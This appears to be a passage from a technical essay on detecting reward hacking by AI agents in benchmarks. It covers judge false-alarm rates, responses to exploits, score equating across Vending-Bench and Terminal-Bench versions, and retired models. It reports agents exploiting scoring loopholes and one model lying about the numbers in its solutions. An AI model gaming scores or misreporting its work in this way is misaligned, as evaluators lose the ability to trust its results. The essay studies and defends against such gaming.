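Even a fairly accurate judge raises mostly false alarms when cheating is rare. The figures in *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* imply that its judges flagged about one in ten of the items that people had cleared. Suppose a judge with the same error rates reads 1,000 traces, 20 of which contain an exploit. It would catch about 17 of the exploits and flag about 98 of the other 980 traces, so only about 15% of its flags would be correct.

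A second judge would help if its mistakes were independent of the first's. Both judges would then flag about 15 exploits and only 10 honest runs. But language models often make the same mistakes. The two judges used by Prasad and colleagues agreed on 93.6% of their decisions, but they could have been wrong together on some of those.

Shao and colleagues reduce false alarms by checking whether a suspicious act changed the score. They first collect anything in a trace that might matter, such as an agent opening a private file. A judge must then show that the benchmark exposed something it should not have, that the agent used it, and that the scorer gave credit for the result. A program checks that the records the judge cites exist. If an agent reads a hidden file but its answer doesn't depend on it, the score still counts.

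People can agree on what an agent did and still disagree about whether it was an exploit. One AutoLab task asked for a sorting network, a fixed sequence of comparisons that puts any list of a given length in order. The agent submitted a published solution with 60 comparisons, which is the best possible, and received full credit. Shao and colleagues count the score as misleading because the trace shows no search for a solution. But an engineer given the same task would sensibly use the published network too. The run would probably not count as a reward hack under the rules in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, since the agent neither bypassed the evaluation nor misrepresented its work.

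Reviewers can also dismiss a correct flag. When peralice skimmed the runs that a grader had flagged for Fable 5.2, the model's explanations were so convincing that the grader seemed to be wrong. A closer look at the code showed that the model had lied about the numbers in its solutions.

When scores are open-ended, the most surprising runs are often also the highest, so misjudging one can seriously distort the results. An exploited run that a reviewer wrongly clears can dominate the average, and throwing out a legitimate run loses the best evidence of what the agent can do. For example, a reviewer who went by how human experts play might have flagged AlphaGo's move 37 against Lee Sedol as a fault in the program.

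## Fixing an environment while keeping scores comparable

If designers leave a confirmed exploit in place, new scores stay comparable with old ones, but the leaderboard increasingly measures how well agents use it. If they fix it, later agents take a different test from earlier ones, and a lower score may mean a weaker agent or a harder environment. Such changes are harder to interpret when scores are open-ended. A mark of 60% on a revised exam is still 60 out of 100, but a reader who sees a balance of $6,000 can't tell how much money was available in the new version.

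### Seven ways to respond

| Response | Cost | Effect on old scores | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbid the strategy in the rules | Almost nothing | Earlier agents played without the rule | Agents may ignore it |
| Void or zero the offending runs | Reading traces | Other runs still count | Undetected exploits remain |
| Rescore stored traces | Little, if the traces exist | All move to the new scoring rule | Agents were pursuing the old goal |
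| Patch and rerun every model | High | New scores replace them | Impossible for retired models |
| Publish a numbered new version | New runs only | Valid for the old version | Breaks the series |
| Report scores with and without the exploit | Reading traces, sometimes reruns | Both figures remain visible | Readers must choose between them |
| Rotate hidden parameters | New settings for each release | Comparable only if the settings are equally hard | Some exploits work whatever the settings |

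A new rule is easy to add but does little to prevent exploits. In the tests by Prasad and colleagues, warning agents against planted shortcuts reduced hacking only slightly. A rule may also draw agents' attention to a strategy they would not otherwise have found. Designers who add a rule still have to read the traces, and they can't fairly apply it to earlier runs.

Voiding a run and scoring it as zero give different averages. In the example from the first section, an agent earned about $6,000 in each of four runs and $100,000 through a loophole in the fifth. Its average is $24,700 with the loophole, $5,875 if the designers void the run and $4,700 if they score it as zero. The average after voiding estimates what the agent earns by honest play, while a zero also penalises it for cheating. But voiding overstates the honest earnings of an agent that uses exploits only when honest trading is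 going badly, because it removes the runs that would have ended worst.

Rescoring needs no new runs, but it can change some models' scores more than others'. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a correction to its statistical method that lowered recent models' time horizons by up to 20% and earlier models' by less.

Rerunning every model in the fixed environment gives the cleanest comparison. A stored copy of Andon Labs' Vending-Bench 2 leaderboard lists 63 models, each with five runs. At GPT-6 Sol's price of $104 a run, repeating all 315 runs would cost about $33,000. Rerunning only five of the models would cost about $2,600.

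Rotating hidden parameters stops agents from relying on memorised values, but it can change how much they can earn. In the earlier vending example, a drink with a reference price of $2 could earn at most $12.03 a day. Raising only the reference price to $3 would increase that maximum to $22.05. The designers would therefore have to give every model the same new settings and rerun some older models on them.

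Reporting both scores is the most transparent response when reviewers can reliably identify the exploit. METR did this with GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon.

Designers can also combine these responses. For example, they might publish a numbered version, keep the old scores beside it, and do bridge runs, in which the same model plays both versions so the two can be compared.

### What changed in Vending-Bench 2

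Andon Labs presents the second version of Vending-Bench as a more realistic test with simpler scoring, not as a repair. Most of its changes are unrelated to exploits.

| Feature | Version 1, in the 2025 paper | Version 2 | Does the change close an exploit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score | Cash plus unsold stock at its purchase price | Bank balance | Partly |
| Length | 2,000 messages | One simulated year | No |
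| Suppliers | Replies based on real product data | Some cheat, and honest ones bargain hard | No |
| Deliveries | Arrive after a few days | Can be late, and suppliers can go out of business | No |
| Customers | Buy goods | Can also demand refunds | No |
| Planning tools | Notes and databases | Better notes, plus reminders | No |
| Sales simulation | Depends on price, calendar and weather | Same listed influences | No |

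The new scoring rule is the change that comes closest to fixing an exploit. Version 1 valued stock at its purchase price, so an agent could not raise its net worth just by buying stock, but a bad purchase did not lower it until the stock was sold. If an agent paid $500 for drinks it could sell for only $100, its net worth still included the full $500. Selling the drinks would lower its net worth by $400, so keeping them was better for its score.

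The 2025 results show how much the rule mattered. Backlund and Petersson report that Claude 3.5 Sonnet's average net worth was $2,218, but only one of its five runs ended with more cash than the $500 it started with. In its best run by net worth, it kept ordering new products when it could have restocked the machine from its storeroom. The researchers attribute this to mismanagement, and nothing suggests the model was exploiting the rule.

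Anyone with the old traces could rescore them by cash alone. That would show how much cash the agents held, but not what they would have done under the new rule, because an agent told that only cash counts has a reason to sell off its stock before the year ends.

The longer run could reorder models without any exploit. In version 1, an agent that used more messages per day got fewer days in which to trade. Take two hypothetical agents:

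| Agent | Messages per day | Profit per day | Profit after 2,000 messages | Profit after a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick | 10 | $30 | $6,000 | $10,950 |
| Careful | 20 | $45 | $4,500 | $16,425 |

The quick agent wins under the message limit, and the careful one wins over a full year. Both results are accurate, but the message limit also rewards agents for using fewer messages.

Version 2 appears to keep the customers' fixed equation, so any advantage from working it out remains.

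### Two models on both versions

Andon Labs now labels the original benchmark "deprecated" and keeps it on a separate page. Two models were tested on both versions, and their results moved in opposite directions.

| Model | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 2 as a share of version 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | About $4,694 | About $1,999 | 43% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | About $4,388 | About $5,478 | 125% |

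No single conversion factor fits both models. Applying Grok 4's ratio to Gemini 3 Pro gives about $1,869 on version 2, roughly a third of what Gemini 3 Pro earned.

Chance may explain some of the difference. If each average has a standard error of about $1,000, similar to the margins on the current leaderboard, the $306 gap between the models on version 1 could easily be due to chance. Their changes differ by $3,785, which is slightly less than two standard errors for a difference calculated from four averages. The two models probably responded differently to the new version, but these averages aren't enough to confirm it.

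The scores also can't show why Grok 4 fell. It may have bargained badly with the tougher suppliers, held too much unsold stock or coped poorly with a longer run. Its fall is not evidence that it had exploited version 1. To separate the causes, Andon Labs could run one model with a single change at a time, such as version 2 with honest suppliers. It could isolate the effect of the scoring rule without new runs by calculating net worth from the version 2 traces.

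### How exam boards link two tests

Exam boards face a similar problem whenever they write new questions. They use equating, a set of statistical methods that adjust scores for differences in difficulty between versions of a test. *Traditional Equating Methodology* (Kolen, 1988) explains the main ways to collect data for equating.

The simplest way to compare scores on two versions of an exam is to give both versions to the same people. If they average 72 out of 100 on the old version and 77 on the new one, the new version is about five points easier. Students may be tired or better practised by the second exam, so examiners vary which version comes first. AI agents don't have this problem if each run starts afresh.

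Examiners can also put some of the same questions in both versions and give each version to a different group. In one of Kolen's examples, group A averages 72% on the old version and group B averages 77% on the new one. On the shared questions, A averages 65% and B averages 75%. Group B scores ten points higher on the shared questions but only five points higher overall, which suggests that the new version is about five points harder. Kolen calls this reasoning a considerable oversimplification, and the method works only if the shared questions resemble the whole test.

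For an AI benchmark, unchanged tasks can serve as the shared questions, and the models in bridge runs as the shared test-takers. Vending-Bench can use only bridge runs, because its simulated year isn't divided into separate tasks.

Linear equating allows the two versions to differ in the spread of their scores as well as in their averages. It converts a new score to the old scale by

old-scale score = M + (S / s) × (new score − m)

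where M and S are the bridge models' mean and standard deviation on the old version, and m and s are the same figures for the new version. With only Grok 4 and Gemini 3 Pro as bridge models, the formula converts Grok 4's $1,999 to $4,388, which is what Gemini 3 Pro earned on version 1. It matches the lower new score to the lower old one, although they belong to different models.

A larger group of models gives a more reliable link. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) uses thousands of language models as the common test-takers for sets of questions. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), from Epoch AI, uses overlapping results to put many different benchmarks on one scale. That scale is useful for tracking general AI progress, but it can't convert scores from one version of a shop simulation to another.

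The main requirement, however many models are used, is that both versions measure the same thing. *The Invariance of Latent and Observed Linking Functions* (Dorans et al., 2014) points out that this can be a complex mixture of skills, but it has to be the same mixture in both versions. Kolen warns that when the assumptions fail, equating can be worse than reporting the unadjusted scores.

### Why an exploit patch breaks the link

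After some repairs, a linear formula can convert old scores to new ones. Suppose a tenth of a benchmark's tasks reject every correct answer. An agent that can solve 50% of all the tasks scores 45%, and one that can solve 90% scores 81%. Fixing the tasks raises the first score by five points and the second by nine, and dividing any old score by 0.9 gives the new one.

An exploit patch does not change scores in such a regular way. Suppose designers close a loophole in a simulated shop and also raise the shop's costs, which cuts profits from legitimate trade by 10%. Models A, B and C never used the loophole. Model D earned $7,000 from legitimate trade and $9,000 through the loophole.

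| Model | Old version | Patched version | Converted using A, B and C | Converted using all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $4,000 | $3,600 | $4,000 | $1,570 |
| B | $6,000 | $5,400 | $6,000 | $7,730 |
| C | $8,000 | $7,200 | $8,000 | $13,890 |
| D | $16,000 | $6,300 | $7,000 | $10,810 |

The last two columns show the patched scores converted to the old scale. A line fitted only to the models that didn't use the loophole converts their scores exactly and gives D the $7,000 it would have earned without it. Including D in the fit makes the conversion wrong for every model. For example, it gives Model C $13,890 on the old version, where C actually earned $8,000.

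This violates population invariance (Dorans and Holland, 2000, *Population Invariance and the Equatability of Tests*). If two tests can be equated, the conversion between their scores should be the same whichever group of test-takers the examiners use to calculate it. Here the conversion depends on whether the group contains an exploiter, because the old score measured both trading and use of the loophole, while the patched score measures only trading.

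Designers should therefore choose bridge models whose traces show no sign of the exploit, and mark the old scores of models that used it as impossible to convert. If they mistakenly use an exploiter as a bridge model, it will also distort the converted scores of models that didn't use the exploit.

Designers can avoid equating if the patch changes nothing for honest agents. In NetHack's Oracle task, described earlier, the repaired check stopped counting sightings made while the hero was hallucinating. A stored run in which the hero never hallucinated would get the same result under either check, so its score remains valid. In the shop, forbidding suppliers to sell below cost might also block a genuine clearance sale, so designers would first have to look for such sales in honest agents' traces.

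### Terminal-Bench and WorkBench

Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks as Software*, provide unusually good bridge data. They audited Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests agents on 89 tasks at a computer's command line, and found faults in 28 tasks despite extensive checks before release. They repaired these tasks for version 2.1 and ran 19 agents on both versions. The best-fitting line was

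version 2.1 score = 2.1 + 1.04 × version 2.0 score

with both scores in percent. An agent that scored 60% on the old version could therefore expect about 64.5% on the new one. The rankings had a correlation of 0.958, and no agent moved more than three places.

Some scores are far from the line. Claude Opus 4.6, running in Anthropic's Claude Code, scored over seven points above it, and the two weakest agents lost accuracy even though the line predicts a gain for every agent. Nineteen of the 28 repaired tasks were hard, so the repairs mostly helped agents that were good enough to solve hard tasks.

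Most of the improvement came from accepting valid solutions that the old tests had rejected. Pass rates on five tasks rose from at most 15% to over 50%, accounting for about 63% of the total change in pass rates on the repaired tasks. Other repairs made tasks stricter, some by removing credit for false solutions. The average therefore combines gains from accepting valid solutions with losses from stricter grading, and designers need task-level results to separate them.

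Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target*, propose a test. If bridge runs show that scores shift by roughly the same amount across agents and rankings stay stable, designers can present the two versions as a linked series, labelled by version number. Otherwise they should treat them as separate benchmarks. Terminal-Bench's rankings are stable, but its score shifts are not clearly equal. Readers can therefore compare the broad order of agents across its two versions, but not an old score with a new one a few points away. Vending-Bench fails both conditions, though the evidence comes from only two models.

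WorkBench is a set of 690 simulated office tasks. In 2024, GPT-4 had the best result, 43%. *WorkBench Revisited* (Styles and Miller, 2026) corrected errors in the tasks and the grading, then scored one bridge model, GPT-4, on both versions. GPT-4 got 49% on the old version and 57% on the corrected one. Claude Fable 5 now scores 97.7%.

The gain is 41 points when measured on the corrected benchmark, and 55 when 97.7% is compared directly with 43%. Eight of the 14 extra points come from the corrections. The other six are the difference between GPT-4's two results on the old version, which may be due to a change the researchers made in how models call tools. With only one bridge model, we can't tell whether the corrections would also have added eight points to a weaker model's score. Styles and Miller conclude that scores from 2024 and 2026 are not directly comparable.

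### Version numbers and frozen games

A version number helps only if it identifies everything that can affect the score. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), which tests agents that operate a computer, defines each release by its tasks, websites, program code and operating-system image. It puts corrections in a new release, leaves the old one unchanged, and compares results only within a release.

*OS-Omni* (2026) applies the same rule to planned changes. It intends to publish new sets of 300 tasks, each harder than the last, and to report every result with its release number. This keeps the benchmark difficult, but without bridge runs, readers can't tell from a lower score on a later set whether agents have improved.

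Sometimes designers are right not to compare scores between versions. *Accelerate Bench* (2026), in which agents make programs run faster, does not compare scores from versions 1.0 and 1.1. Besides revising the tasks and checks, the researchers changed the computing platform and some agents' settings. Four of the twelve agents had also run only once per task on version 1.0, so small differences between the versions could easily have been due to chance.

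Old results often lack a version number. *Deprecating Benchmarks* (2025) suggests assuming that any test reported before the date of a change used the previous version. The assumption doesn't help with later tests, since a developer may still be using an old copy.

The NetHack Learning Environment, for example, is frozen at NetHack 3.6.6, so a program from the 2021 contest and a language model from 2026 face the same monsters and bugs. However, any exploitable bug in that version remains. If the designers adopted a newer game, they could use AutoAscend, the hand-written program that won the contest, as a bridge agent. No company can retire it, although its code might need changes to work with the new game.

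Even if the game stays fixed, scores may not be comparable when the interface changes. A post in ICLR Blogposts points out that many agents could not see the contents of NetHack's menus, and proposes showing them and letting agents select items directly. Together with other interface changes, this modestly increased how much of the dungeon a trained agent explored. Cupiał and colleagues also raised language models' NetHack scores sharply by giving them ready-made routines. Reports of NetHack scores therefore need to identify the interface as well as the game.

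A benchmark that depends on the outside world can change even if its designers do nothing. Twelve of the 28 faulty tasks in Terminal-Bench broke after release because software packages, websites or other services changed. Vending-Bench agents search the live internet for suppliers, so they may find different wholesalers in 2026 than in 2025, even with identical code.

### Models that nobody can rerun

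Bridge runs require models that are still available. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* gives 22 October 2025 as the scheduled retirement date for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the leader in the first Vending-Bench paper. Version 2 appeared after that date, so nobody could use this model to link the two versions. Anthropic has scheduled Claude Sonnet 4.5, which ran on both versions, for retirement on 30 November 2026.

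The problem affects research beyond agent benchmarks. *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress* (Dong, Locatelli and colleagues, 2026) examined 20,575 papers on language processing that used closed models from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. By June 2026, 34.3% of the papers had at least one model that the companies had shut down. Only 14% of mentions of closed models gave the exact version, so researchers may not know which model to rerun even when it is still available.

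Models can become unavailable quickly. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) reports that four of the eight model variants in its comparison were withdrawn a month after the measurements. *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications* (2026) reports an average gap of 546 days between a biomedical paper's publication and the retirement of a model it used.

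Anthropic gave developers about two months' notice before retiring Claude Sonnet 4.5. That is long enough to rerun the model on an existing version of a benchmark, but not on one that its designers haven't written yet. Designers planning a new version can use a draft to test models that are about to be retired, but any later change to the draft would make those scores less comparable with scores on the final version.

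Stored traces are the best substitute for rerunning a retired model. Designers can use them to recalculate the model's score under a new rule, void exploited runs, or check whether a narrow patch would have affected its runs. They can't use them to replay the model in a changed environment, because the traces don't show how it would have responded to new inputs, such as a different reply from a supplier.

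Models with downloadable weights can serve as bridge models for longer, since anyone who keeps a copy can rerun them. But the strongest models are usually closed. A link based on weaker models that earn up to $8,000 would have to extrapolate well beyond its data to convert a score of $16,000, and would not account for exploits that only stronger models can find.

Retirement can also affect the simulator itself. In the first version of Vending-Bench, GPT-4o wrote the suppliers' replies and set the numbers used to model customer demand. OpenAI has announced a retirement date for GPT-4o, according to the biomedical study. After that date, anyone running that version will need another model to play the suppliers and set demand for new products, and the replacement may agree to different deals.
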